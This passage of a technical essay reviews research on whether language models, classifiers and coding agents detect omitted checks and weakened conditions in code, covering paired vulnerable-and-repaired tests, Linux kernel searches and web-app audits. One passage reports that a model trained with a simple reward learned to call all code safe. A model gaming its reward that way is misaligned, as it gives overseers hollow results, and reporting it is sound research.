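missing = [line for line in original if line not in kept]
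```

A model that can write and run code could use the same method. Fu and colleagues note that a simple program could solve their tasks, but they tested models only on reading. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent with a comparison tool would do.

No such program can find a check that nobody wrote, because it has no original to compare the code with. AbsenceBench is easier than code review in this respect, since its prompt asks about missing lines and contains the answer. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their setup may overestimate how well models would do in more realistic situations.

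It could also underestimate them. A reviewer doesn't need to compare two long documents line by line to notice that `transfer` never checks who owns the account, so a model that is poor at exact comparison could still know that the check belongs there.

### More realistic additions

The insertion test exaggerates how easily models find inserted flaws. The added lines came from a *Harry Potter* dataset, and the model was told in the prompt that the extra lines related to *Harry Potter* characters, so it could pick out a sentence about Hogwarts in a diff without looking at the original. According to the paper's appendix, the pull-request prompt ended with a request for missing lines instead of added ones, and the models still scored between 86% and 97%. The line that logs a session key in the bank example would be much harder to spot, because it looks like ordinary code.

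Experiments with more plausible additions still find a gap. Chen and colleagues found one with answer keys, and *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found one with medical notes. Fox and colleagues gave a model a consultation transcript and asked it to judge a note summarizing the consultation. Some notes were missing a fact from the transcript, and others had a fact added or altered. As in code review, the model had no correct version of the note to compare with.

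The researchers tried eight ways of asking a GPT-family model, which answered without reasoning first. They measured how often the model scored the flawed note lower than the correct one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.50. The results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Omissions were hardest to detect when the note still mentioned the fact elsewhere. A similar problem might arise in code that checks ownership in one branch but not another.

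Placeholders can't help here, because a reviewer who knew where to put them would already have found the omission. Fox and colleagues got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one was in the note, so that it no longer had to answer an open question about what was missing. The best of the original eight methods that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the correct notes, a difference that could be due to chance. A single prompt that made the model list and check facts flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the correct notes.

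That prompt also gave the model room to reason. Without room to reason, it scored only 0.55 on omissions in the paired comparison, so asking for a list wasn't enough on its own. Even with reasoning, the model missed nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions. Lead author Sebastian Fox works at Composo, which uses model judges in its own evaluations. The study is about medicine, so the exact rates shouldn't be applied to code.

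People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and they caught omissions about as often as incorrect statements. The tasks and texts differed from those given to the models, so the comparison is only rough.

For code, a similar list would contain everything a function must refuse, such as negative amounts and requests from people who don't own the account. Some of the people who found the missing bound in the vacation program did something similar by going through every input. Fox and colleagues' model could take its list from the transcript, but a code reviewer has no such source unless the project's developers have written down its rules.

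## Paired tests on flawed and repaired code

When a project repairs a vulnerability, its version history keeps the code from just before and after the repair. Many repairs add or tighten a check, so the two versions may differ only in that check. In a paired test, a reviewer judges each version separately and passes only by calling the old one flawed and the new one sound. In studies from 2025 and 2026, language models passed on fewer than a third of real vulnerabilities, mostly because they gave both versions the same verdict.

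### Four outcomes for a pair

Suppose the flawed version of `transfer` lacks the ownership test and the repaired version has it. A reviewer's two verdicts can combine in four ways:

- Correct: the reviewer calls the flawed version flawed and the repaired version sound.
- Both flawed: the reviewer objects to both versions.
- Both sound: the reviewer approves both versions.
- Reversed: the reviewer approves the flawed version and objects to the repaired one.

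Here are invented results for three reviewers who each judge ten pairs:

| Reviewer | Correct | Both flawed | Both sound | Reversed | Recall | False alarms on repaired code | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to everything | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Reads the code | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 70% | 50% | 0.64 |

The reviewer who objects to everything has perfect recall and the best F1 score, but also objects to all the repaired code. This reviewer's pair score, the share of pairs in the "correct" column, is 0%, compared with 30% for the reviewer who reads the code.

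A reviewer who objects to each version at random with probability *p* gets *p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs right on average. That is 9% if *p* is 10%, and at most 25%, which is the score for flipping a coin. Models often score below 25% because they give nearly identical texts the same answer, so a low score doesn't mean that a model is guessing.

It helps to compare correct pairs with reversed ones. If a reviewer's verdicts have nothing to do with the repair, the two should be about equally common. The difference between them also has a simple meaning:

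correct − reversed = recall − false-alarm rate on repaired code

Pairs in the "both flawed" column add equally to recall and to false alarms, so they cancel out when the false-alarm rate is subtracted from recall. For the reviewer who reads the code, that difference is 70% − 50% = 20%, which equals the 30% of pairs judged correctly minus the 10% judged the wrong way round.

### Recent vulnerabilities, one function at a time

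The four outcomes come from PrimeVul, a benchmark that Ding and colleagues published in 2024. *From Lab to Reality* (Lu and Lagaisse, 2025) reports that PrimeVul exposed duplicated functions and unreliable labels in earlier collections and showed that even GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did little better than guessing under realistic conditions.

Lu and Lagaisse built a newer test from vulnerabilities in Linux and Chromium made public on or after 1 May 2025. They chose that date because models released earlier were unlikely to have seen the repairs in training. The test has 263 pairs from 200 vulnerabilities, all checked by hand. They gave four downloadable models one function at a time and asked for a one-word label. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model got right with three prompts, counting unreadable answers as wrong.

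| Model | Plain question | With labelled examples | With a list of things to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 5.7 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 4.2 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

The best result in the table is 15 pairs and the worst is one pair. The list of things to consider included "missing validation or sanitization", but three of the four models did worse with the list than with the plain question. The prompt asked only for the label, and Lu and Lagaisse had turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so the models had little room to work through the list. Fox and colleagues' model also did poorly when given a list but no room to reason.

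With the plain question, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite flagged at least one flawed function in 68 of the 200 vulnerabilities (34%). But it got only 15 pairs right, so for at least 53 of those 68 vulnerabilities, it must also have flagged the repaired version of every flawed function it flagged. Counting only the flawed versions would have made it look far more capable.

LineVul, a small classifier of an older kind, shows an extreme form of the same problem. The copy that Lu and Lagaisse trained on the Devign dataset detected all 200 vulnerabilities but got no pairs right, because it labeled nearly every function vulnerable.

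These scores are all far below 25%. But Lu and Lagaisse don't report how many pairs the models reversed, so it is unclear whether the few correct pairs reflect any sensitivity to the repair. The models were also small or already dated in 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### Requiring the right reason

A model can correctly call a function vulnerable while describing a flaw that isn't there. *VULPO* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore required models to identify the actual flaw. Its test has 985 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul and a similar collection. The models also received some of the surrounding code, including functions within two calls of the one under review.

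Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the answers using the public description of each vulnerability and its repair. An answer about a flawed version counted as correct only if it identified that vulnerability. An answer about a repaired version counted as an error if it claimed that the same vulnerability was still there. Li and colleagues checked 400 of the grader's decisions by hand and found one mistake.

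The results are percentages of pairs, averaged over eight attempts at each pair. Li and colleagues made VULPO-4B by training Qwen3-4B further.

| Model | Correct | Flaw reported in both | Flaw reported in neither | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 22.5 | 3.6 | 72.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.2 | 4.2 | 71.0 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.7 | 3.3 | 75.2 | 1.9 |
| o4-mini | 16.0 | 2.2 | 80.7 | 1.1 |
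| Qwen3-4B | 7.5 | 1.2 | 87.6 | 3.8 |
| VULPO-4B | 22.6 | 5.4 | 65.8 | 6.2 |

A guesser would have to name the particular flaw in this test, so the coin-flip figure of 25% doesn't apply. Comparing correct and reversed pairs still works, and here it favours the models. DeepSeek-V3.1 reported the flaw in 26% of its answers about flawed versions but in only 5.5% of its answers about repaired ones. For o4-mini, the figures were 18% and 3.3%. When these models identified the flaw, they usually reported it only in the flawed version. Their main difficulty was identifying it in the first place, which fits the evidence from AbsenceBench that models can check for a particular item but struggle when they aren't told what to look for.

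Misses are so common in this test partly because the grading is strict. Li and colleagues examined 6,560 answers from DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model. The model correctly called the code vulnerable in 5,527 answers, but only about 1,900 of those identified the real cause, based on the paper's percentages. Yes-or-no grading would have counted all 5,527 as detections.

The grading is more lenient on repaired code. If a model wrongly reports some other vulnerability there, the answer doesn't count as a false alarm, so the actual false-alarm rates are probably higher than 5.5% and 3.3%.

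Li and colleagues trained VULPO-4B by having it attempt many reviews and rewarding the better answers. They based 40% of the reward on the verdict, 20% on the location of the relevant code and 40% on the explanation. On repaired code, the model earned the location reward by explaining how the added code prevents the vulnerability. A simpler scheme that rewarded only the right CWE class had failed because the model learned to call everything safe, which is easier than identifying a flaw.

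The training tripled Qwen3-4B's pair score, to about the level of DeepSeek-V3.1, a model roughly 150 times larger. But the trained model, VULPO-4B, also raised more false alarms. In 11.6% of its answers about repaired code, it claimed that the old flaw was still present, about twice the rate of DeepSeek-V3.1 and more than twice its own rate before training.

### A classifier trained on pairs

In *PatchCon*, Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse (2026) trained a classifier of the same name that gives each function a vulnerability score between 0 and 1 but no explanation. It has only 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and can't read a specification or discuss the code as a language-model reviewer can. But it shows how much a program can learn about repairs from the text of single functions.

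PatchCon turns each function into a list of numbers. Training adds a penalty when a flawed function and a sound one get similar lists, and doubles it when the sound function is the repaired version of the flawed one. When Lu and colleagues left these pairs out of the training data, PatchCon's pair score fell from 32.6% to 7.2%.

They compared it with several other classifiers, including UniXcoder and CodeBERT, and with Vul-RAG, a system that gives GPT-4o relevant lessons from past vulnerabilities and their fixes. The table gives percentages of pairs, all of which come from the Linux kernel.

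| System | Pairs | Correct | Both flawed | Both sound | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 432 | 0.5 | 99.5 | 0 | 0 |
| CodeBERT | 432 | 4.9 | 87.5 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| PatchCon | 432 | 32.6 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 12.0 |
| Vul-RAG with GPT-4o | 585 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 32.0 | 9.7 |
| PatchCon on vulnerabilities from May 2025 | 111 | 16.2 | 43.2 | 29.7 | 10.8 |

UniXcoder behaved much like the hypothetical reviewer who objects to everything. It got two of the 432 pairs right, but its F1 score was 0.67, higher than PatchCon's 0.61.

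These systems gave a yes-or-no verdict on each version of the code, so random guessing would get both versions right in 25% of pairs. PatchCon and Vul-RAG beat that only narrowly. But each got about three times as many pairs right as it reversed, by passing the flawed version and flagging the repaired one, and this is better evidence that they respond to repairs. Their scores come from different sets of pairs, with 59 pairs in common. PatchCon got 22 of those right and Vul-RAG got 17, but 59 pairs are too few to rank the two systems.

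PatchCon's advantage mostly disappears on newer vulnerabilities. Of the 111 pairs from May 2025, it got 18 right and reversed 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One reason may be that many of the 432 earlier test pairs came from vulnerabilities that had other functions in the training data. On 154 pairs from vulnerabilities that were not in its training data, PatchCon scored 24.0%.

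### Added checks, tightened conditions and other repairs

These studies group their results by CWE class, and a single class can include repairs that add a check, repairs that tighten a condition, and other repairs. Lu and colleagues also group theirs by the size of the repair. The ideal evidence would separate the three kinds of repair.

The papers print six repairs as examples. Three add a check. Two of these test whether a function returned an empty result, and the third tests whether a file's index number is within bounds. A fourth repair tightens an existing condition by adding a case it should stop. Of the other two, one corrects a size passed to another function and one changes when the program frees some memory. The researchers picked these repairs as illustrations, so the proportions may not hold for the full test sets.

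Lu and colleagues give PatchCon's scores for three of the six. A higher score means that the classifier rates the function as more likely to be vulnerable.

| Repair | Kind | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the case `set->dead` to a condition | tightened condition | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Add bounds checks on an index number | added check | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Add a test for an empty result after requesting memory | added check | 0.998 | 0.999 |

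The classifier registered the tightened condition and the bounds checks but not the test for an empty result. Lu and colleagues suggest that kernel code so often requests memory and then uses it, with or without a test, that adding one small test barely changes how the classifier represents the function. Three cases are too few to show whether added checks are harder to recognize than tightened conditions.

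Of the 432 pairs, 195 differ in only one or two lines. A repair that tightens a condition or adds a short check would usually fall in this group, as would other small edits. PatchCon got 33.3% of these pairs right, and 21.4% of those differing in more than ten lines. Small repairs were therefore not especially hard for PatchCon, though they might be harder for a model that hasn't trained on pairs.

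The results by CWE class in Li and colleagues' test suggest that some omitted checks are much harder to catch than others. Models had relatively high recall for copying data into a buffer without checking its size, which is by definition an omitted check. They all did poorly on improper access control, where the missing code is often a permission check. Li and colleagues explain that risky copying has a recognizable pattern, while a reviewer has to infer a program's access rules. Human reviewers at Chromium OS also had more trouble with access control.

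### Wrong conditions in ordinary code

Weakened conditions also cause bugs unrelated to security, such as a loop that stops one step too early. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested models on ordinary bugs in short programs. They used over 700 tasks from three public collections, each with a written description of what the program should do, one correct program and one faulty one. The models judged whether each program met its description without running it.

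Jin and Chen tried three prompts. In the first, they asked the model only for a verdict. In the second, they added a request for an explanation, and in the third, they also requested a corrected program if the model rejected the original. The table gives results for HumanEval, a collection of 164 Python problems. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of correct programs that the model rejected, and the second is the percentage of faulty programs that it accepted.

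| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2 / 2.4 | 34.1 / 1.2 | 36.0 / 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 2.4 | 58.5 / 0 | 73.2 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 8.5 | 23.2 / 7.3 | 34.1 / 5.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 / 6.7 | 31.1 / 14.6 | 48.8 / 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 17.1 | 86.6 / 6.7 | 84.1 / 6.1 |

The paper doesn't report pair scores, but these rates set limits on them. When asked only for a verdict, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o must each have judged between 71% and 74% of the pairs correctly. These scores are far higher than those on real vulnerabilities, perhaps because the programs are short and come with a description of what they should do. The models may also have seen these problems in training, since HumanEval has been public for years.

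Asking GPT-4o for an explanation and a fix cut its pair score to about 27%, only because it rejected many more correct programs. On MBPP, a larger collection of Python problems, the same request raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451 and lowered the number of faulty programs it accepted from 19 to about zero. That is roughly 14 extra false alarms for each extra fault caught, in a test where half of the programs are faulty. The ratio would be much worse in a working project, where few changes are faulty.

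Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the newest of the five models, changed less on HumanEval but rejected 58.5% of the correct MBPP programs even when asked only for a verdict. The exact rates are also unstable. The paper gives Claude's rejection rate with the third prompt on HumanEval as 36.0% in one table and 46.0% in another, perhaps from separate runs.

#### The faults that models accept or invent

Jin and Chen group the faults that models accepted by collection rather than by type of bug, so their figures don't show whether models accept weakened conditions more often than other bugs. Acceptance rates were highest on QuixBugs, a set of classic algorithms with known defects. When asked only for a verdict, Mistral Small 3.1 accepted 40% of the faulty programs in that set, Gemini 2.0 Flash 22.5% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 5%.

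Models that rejected a faulty program were asked to explain the bug and fix it, and GPT-4o compared their explanations with the known type of bug. The explanations matched in 81% of cases where the program lacked some logic, but in only 47% of cases where it used a wrong operator, the category that would include `<` in place of `<=`.

This may not mean that models understand missing code better than wrong conditions, because it leaves out every fault the models accepted, and they may tend to describe a bug as something missing. In one of the paper's examples, a loop that counts the digits of a number stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model identified the faulty condition and correctly predicted that the results would be wrong, but described the cause as missing logic.

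When models wrongly rejected correct programs, their explanations often resembled reports of weakened conditions or omitted checks. In 13% of the 4,190 explanations, the model called a correct boundary wrong, for example by claiming that a `<` should have been `<=`. In another 14%, it faulted the program for not meeting a requirement that wasn't in the description. Such a model can appear good at finding these faults because it reports them in flawed and correct code alike, so its recall means little without its false-alarm rate.

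#### Testing the proposed fix

Jin and Chen removed many of the false alarms with a filter. When a model rejects a program and supplies a fix, the filter runs the original and the fix on the collection's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If both versions pass and behave the same, the filter treats the fix as unnecessary and changes the verdict to acceptance. With the filter, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rejection rate for correct HumanEval programs fell from 46.0% to 8.7%, while its acceptance rate for faulty ones rose only from 1.9% to 3.1%.

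Using this filter would be risky for omitted checks. Suppose a model correctly reports that `transfer` accepts negative amounts and adds the missing check. If no test transfers a negative amount, the original and the fixed code will produce the same test results, and the filter will discard a correct report. A programmer who forgets a check may well forget to test for it too. The filter is safer when the tests include values and requests that the program must refuse.

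### Checks made in other functions

One objection to paired tests is that a function shown alone can look unsafe when its callers already make the missing check. *From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) describes models raising false alarms when the context they are given omits a check made elsewhere, and missing vulnerabilities when it omits what would trigger them.

The objection is strongest for Lu and Lagaisse's test, in which models saw one function and had to answer yes or no. A model might reasonably flag the repaired version because some other check seems to be missing, when in fact the callers perform it. The flag might even be correct, because a repaired function can contain another vulnerability that nobody has found. Some repairs also span several functions. One Linux kernel repair changed two functions in different files. Lu and Lagaisse's method turns such a repair into two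 pairs, although neither function may look vulnerable by itself.

Missing context explains fewer errors when a model has to name the flaw. If the repair added an ownership test to `transfer`, a model that still reports a missing ownership test has misread code it was given. The stronger models in Li and colleagues' VULPO study rarely made that mistake. Far more often they failed to mention the flaw in either version, which missing context could partly explain.

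In individual cases, context can determine whether a model finds a missing check. One VULPO example is a Linux function that uses the result of `devm_kasprintf` without checking whether it is empty. The call can return an empty result when memory runs out, but nothing in the calling function shows this. Qwen3-4B consistently judged such code safe when given only the calling function, and found the missing check when also given the code of the called functions.

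All the models in the VULPO table received surrounding code, but they still failed to report the flaw in either version of 66% to 88% of pairs. Missing context can't explain all of these failures, but it may explain some, because the models still weren't shown checks more than two calls away.

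## Searches of real codebases for missing checks

In a paired test, someone has already picked out the flawed function. A reviewer searching a whole program for omitted checks also has to work out where checks belong. Similar code, documentation and past fixes can show this. For example, if someone fixed `pay_bill` by adding an ownership check, `transfer` may need the same check.

Researchers were finding missing checks by searching real codebases before language models could review code. Models can now write the search rule from a single bug fix, or work out what a programmer must have assumed. They find real omissions, but they also often report a check as missing when it is elsewhere in the program.

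### Comparing similar code

In *Detecting Missing-Check Bugs via Semantic- and Context-Aware Criticalness and Constraints Inferences*, Lu, Pakki and Wu (2019) built Crix, a tool to find omitted checks in the kernel (the core) of the Linux operating system. They had examined 200 recent vulnerabilities from a public database and found that developers had fixed 119 (59.5%) by adding a check.

Crix contains no language model. It works in four steps:

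1. It finds the checks that programmers have already written. An `if` statement counts as a security check when one branch handles an error and the other carries on as normal. About 308,000 of the kernel's 1,028,000 conditional statements fit this definition.
2. It records which values those checks test, on the assumption that a value worth testing in one place may be worth testing in others.
3. For each value, it collects pieces of code that handle the value in similar circumstances, such as all the functions that call the same function and use its result.
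4. It calculates how many of those pieces lack the check:

share without the check = pieces without it ÷ all comparable pieces

Crix reports the exceptions as possible bugs if they make up a small share of the cases. The main experiment used a threshold of 15%. For example, if 40 functions request memory in the same way and 38 test whether the request succeeded, the other two are 5% of the total, so Crix reports them.

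This method needs many examples. In the bank program, `transfer` is the only one of three functions that touch an account without an ownership test, so 33% lack the test and the method would not flag `transfer`. At this threshold, it flags a single exception only if at least six similar functions have the check. If no function has the check, the method cannot detect the omission because it has no example to compare against.

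Crix can also miss some weakened conditions. It ignores the exact numbers in a condition, so it treats `len < 8` and `len < 16` as the same check. This keeps Crix from reporting many harmless differences, but it means Crix can't tell a correct limit from one that is too loose.

Crix analysed the kernel in about an hour and made 804 reports. The researchers judged 278 of them (35%) to be new bugs. One table in the paper lists only 500 reports as analysed, so if the researchers never read the rest, the share is 56%. They sent the maintainers a patch for each of the 278 bugs, and the maintainers accepted 151. The bugs had been in the kernel for more than four and a half years on average, so many people had presumably read or worked on the code without noticing them.

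In almost half of the false alarms, Crix failed to track which variables referred to the same data, which can make it miss an existing check. In another quarter, the missing check was unnecessary, for instance because the code was for debugging. Lu, Pakki and Wu also measured recall by undoing the fixes for 350 known missing-check bugs. With the threshold at 13%, Crix missed only 5% of them. However, people had already found these bugs, and undiscovered ones may be harder to detect.

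Other tools from the same period had similar success. *PeX* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2019) reported 36 new errors in the kernel's permission checks, and kernel developers confirmed 14. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared similar paths through the code of four systems and found 161 security bugs. Maintainers accepted 136 of their patches.

### Turning one repair into a rule

Unlike Crix, which needs a majority of correct examples, BugStone needs only one repair. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with the kernel function `create_singlethread_workqueue`, which sets up a queue of tasks and returns an empty result if it fails. In 2016, a developer repaired a driver that used the result without testing it. The kernel's history contains 16 separate repairs of this omission, because each person fixed only the case they had run into.

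BugStone starts with the repair and the whole function around it. A language model turns these into a short rule that a particular function can fail, so any caller must test its result before using it. An ordinary program then lists every place in the kernel that calls that function, and the model judges each one against the rule. In this example, the model flagged 10 of the 197 places. The researchers found that four of them broke the rule and three were bugs like the original.

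The researchers measured the benefit of a rule on 850 earlier kernel repairs of 80 recurring kinds. They used one repair of each kind as the example and gave the models paired tests on the other 770. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right in 2025.

| Model | Asked only to find bugs | Given the rule |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 37.3 | 83.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29.1 | 80.8 |
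| Llama 4 | 17.3 | 79.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.0 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 20.0 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 16.8 | 52.5 |

Every model improved greatly when given the rule. The rule names the function and the missing step, so the model doesn't have to identify what might be missing. This is strong evidence that the models' poor results on paired tests come largely from failing to identify what to look for.

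In 194 of the 770 pairs, the flawed version fails to test a return value. Llama 4 got 85.4% of these right, compared with 75.7% of the 440 pairs in which the flawed version fails to clean up after an error. Omitted checks were therefore among the easier faults once the model had a rule. Across all kinds of fault, most of its misses came from failing to work through every case, especially in long functions with several places to inspect.

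Removing an instruction to analyse the code line by line affected some models more than others. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 71.4% to 7.3%, while the score of o4-mini, which reasons before answering anyway, barely changed.

#### The search of the Linux kernel

Wu and colleagues then applied 135 rules to the kernel. BugStone listed 148,664 places to inspect, and Llama 4 flagged 22,568 of them. The researchers checked a random sample of 400 flagged places and confirmed that 246 broke a rule, a precision of 62%, compared with 92% on the 770 pairs.

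The drop in precision doesn't mean that the model did worse on the kernel, because flaws may be rarer there than in the paired test, where half of the functions were flawed. If one in ten places in the kernel broke a rule, then with the same recall (86%) and false-alarm rate (about 7%), the model would flag about 15% of all places, as it did, and its precision would be about 57%.

Breaking a rule isn't always a bug. Some of the 246 cases are in code that runs only while part of the kernel is starting up. Maintainers told the researchers that failures there are unlikely and that the part would simply exit if one occurred.

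It is also unclear how many of the 246 confirmed cases are omitted checks. Of the 135 rules, 54 require a test of a return value, but Wu and colleagues group the confirmed cases by consequence. They list 85 type errors, 80 leaks of memory or other resources, and 22 cases that could make the kernel use an invalid pointer. The rest are miscellaneous. An invalid pointer is a common result of an unchecked return value, so omitted checks may be a small minority. The 194 pairs are better evidence about omitted checks than the 22,568 reports.

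The paper doesn't report how many bugs maintainers confirmed or how many patches they accepted. Its conclusion describes the 246 cases as previously unreported, but an earlier passage says that people had already discussed several of the problems without fixing them. BugStone's 62% and Crix's 35% aren't directly comparable because the researchers didn't run Crix on the same kernel, the two tools looked for different faults, and BugStone's figure counts broken rules that may be harmless.

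### Inferring what the programmer assumed

Both tools work only if somebody has written the right check at least once. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) avoid this requirement by asking a model what the programmer must have believed. They credit the basic idea to Engler and colleagues, who used hand-written templates to extract such beliefs in 2001. For example, a programmer who tests whether a pointer is empty must believe that it could be, so using the same pointer elsewhere without a test is suspicious. A language model can also work with beliefs that nobody has written a template for.

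One of the paper's examples is very similar to `transfer`. In PublicCMS, a program for managing websites, a function cancels a payment after checking that the payment is still pending and belongs to the same site as the request. The method, named CREED, uses one prompt to take the model through these steps:

- What does the code do? It cancels a payment after checking only the site and the payment's status.
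- What did the programmer assume? Belonging to the same site is enough to authorize the cancellation.
- Is that reasonable? No, because permission to use a site is different from permission to cancel a particular payment.
- When would it go wrong? A user could cancel a payment that belongs to someone else on the same site.

The missing ownership check is hard to see in the code, but CREED turns the assumption behind it into a written claim that the model can read and reject. Chen and colleagues' work suggests that models are much better at judging visible claims than at noticing omissions.

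#### Results on fifty vulnerable functions

Liu and Böhme tested CREED on 50 vulnerable functions from 45 projects in ten programming languages. The vulnerabilities were disclosed between September 2025 and March 2026, after the training cutoff of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model used in the test. A method got credit only if it explained the known flaw. GPT-5.4 graded the explanations, and the researchers checked every match it accepted.

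The evaluation compared CREED with four other methods that used the same model. The first prompted the model for an expert's step-by-step analysis, and the second used its built-in reasoning mode. The third, VulTrial, has several copies of the model debate each finding. The fourth, RepoAudit, searches whole repositories for three kinds of memory fault.

| Method | Known flaws found, of 50 | Pairs correct, of 50 | Total findings | Findings per known flaw found |
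|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREED | 39 | 33 | 310 | 7.9 |
| Built-in reasoning | 34 | 26 | 384 | 11.3 |
| Expert prompt | 27 | 27 | 141 | 5.2 |
| VulTrial | 21 | 20 | 69 | 3.3 |
| RepoAudit | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8.0 |

RepoAudit's score means little, because only two of the 50 flaws were of a kind it looks for.

CREED found five more flaws than built-in reasoning, a small difference on 50 functions. If a person read only the first finding for each function, built-in reasoning would do better, with 27 known flaws to CREED's 23. CREED does better when the person reads at least two findings per function. It also used about twice as many tokens, and the researchers left the reasoning mode off, so it is unclear how much of its advantage comes from examining assumptions rather than from writing more before answering.

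The expert prompt's score may be the more surprising one. With that prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 54% of pairs right, while the best model in Li and colleagues' VULPO study got under 23% in 2025. Both tests required the right explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is newer than the models in that study, but Liu and Böhme also used different software and chose functions that contained the root cause of the flaw. The two scores suggest progress, but it's unclear how much of it came from better models.

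Liu and Böhme don't report how many of the 50 flaws were omitted checks. Their closest category is a group of 21 flaws that no general pattern could describe, because they depend on who may do what, what a value means, or whether an existing check is good enough. CREED found 15 of these (71%) and 24 of the other 29 (83%). The expert prompt found 9 (43%) and 18 (62%). Both did somewhat worse on the 21 flaws, which include missing authorization, but the numbers are too small to be sure of the difference.

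Two of CREED's misses show the limits of inference. In one project, a user without permission to download a file could still share it. Recognizing that as a flaw requires knowing the project's own policy, which wasn't in the code. The other was a weakened condition in a function meant to reject dangerous text substitutions. The model listed many substitutions that might get through, but not the one that did.

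#### False alarms from CREED

The researchers checked CREED's first finding for each function and judged 37 of the 50 correct. Of these, 23 described the known flaw and 14 described other vulnerabilities. Developers had already patched 11 of the 14, and the researchers were preparing to report the other three. They did not count any confirmations by maintainers.

In 10 of the 13 false findings, CREED correctly described how the code could fail but missed a safeguard in another function. It examines only one function at a time, so it can't check whether the rest of the program prevents the conditions for an attack.

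Precision would probably be lower in a search of a whole program, since every function in this test was known to be vulnerable. The volume of findings is also a problem. CREED averaged about six per function, and at that rate a program with 5,000 functions would produce about 31,000.

### Missing authorization in eleven web applications

In *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), the security company Semgrep tested coding agents on whole applications. Semgrep sells a competing scanner, which its *Code Security* page advertises as able to detect broken authorization, so it benefits if general-purpose agents look inadequate on their own.

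Semgrep ran two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (using Claude Sonnet 4) and OpenAI's Codex (using o4-mini), each on the same 11 open-source Python web applications, totaling more than 800,000 lines of code. The agents searched each application for six classes of vulnerability, one class at a time. Semgrep's researchers then reviewed all 445 reports by hand and tested most of the authorization reports on running applications.

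The table shows how many reports were real. Semgrep calls the first class insecure direct object reference (IDOR), the form of missing authorization in which a user changes a record number in a request and gets someone else's record.

| Class | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authorization (IDOR) | 13 of 59 (22%) | 0 of 5 |
| Authentication bypass | 6 of 58 (10%) | 5 of 37 (14%) |
| SQL injection | 2 of 38 (5%) | 0 of 5 |
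| Cross-site scripting | 12 of 74 (16%) | 0 of 28 |
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) | 5 of 36 (14%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Server-side request forgery (making the server contact an address the attacker chooses) | 8 of 65 (12%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Claude Code found 46 real vulnerabilities and Codex found 21, but more than 80% of each agent's reports were false positives. Of Claude Code's reports of missing authorization, 78% were false positives.

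The prompt may have encouraged false alarms. Whether or not an application had vulnerabilities of the given class, the researchers told the agent that someone had already reported several and asked it to find them all. Many reports of missing authorization looked right until the researchers tested them, so studies that confirm findings only by reading the code may overstate precision.

#### Comparison with injection flaws

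Claude Code's reports of missing authorization were more accurate than its reports of injection. This suggests that the main difficulty was not how visible a flaw is, because SQL injection and cross-site scripting leave a dangerous operation in the code, such as a query built from a user's text, while missing authorization does not.

Semgrep's explanation is that agents are good at reasoning about what code is for and bad at following data through a program. To confirm an injection flaw, an agent must trace the user's text to the dangerous operation and check that nothing makes it safe on the way. The operation may be easy to see, but the evidence that it is unsafe can be spread over many files.

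However, 10 of Claude Code's 13 real findings of missing authorization came from one application, where all 10 of its reports were correct. In the other applications, only 3 of its 49 reports (6%) were correct, about the same rate as for SQL injection. Codex had no correct reports in either class.

These figures also measure precision rather than recall, which can't be calculated because nobody knows how many flaws the applications contained. If SQL injection was rare in them, precision would be low even for an agent that found every case. The study therefore can't show whether agents miss omitted checks more often than injection flaws.

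#### Different results from identical runs

Semgrep repeated the search for missing authorization three times on three of the applications. On one of them, the same prompt gave 3 findings, then 6, then 11, with only partial overlap. On another, only the first run reported a search function without an authorization check.

So a single run that finds nothing is weak evidence that no check is missing. Semgrep suspects that agents lose details when they summarize a large codebase to fit the amount of text they can process at once, but it didn't test this. Repeated runs can find more flaws, but they also produce more false alarms to read.

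### Protection in another file

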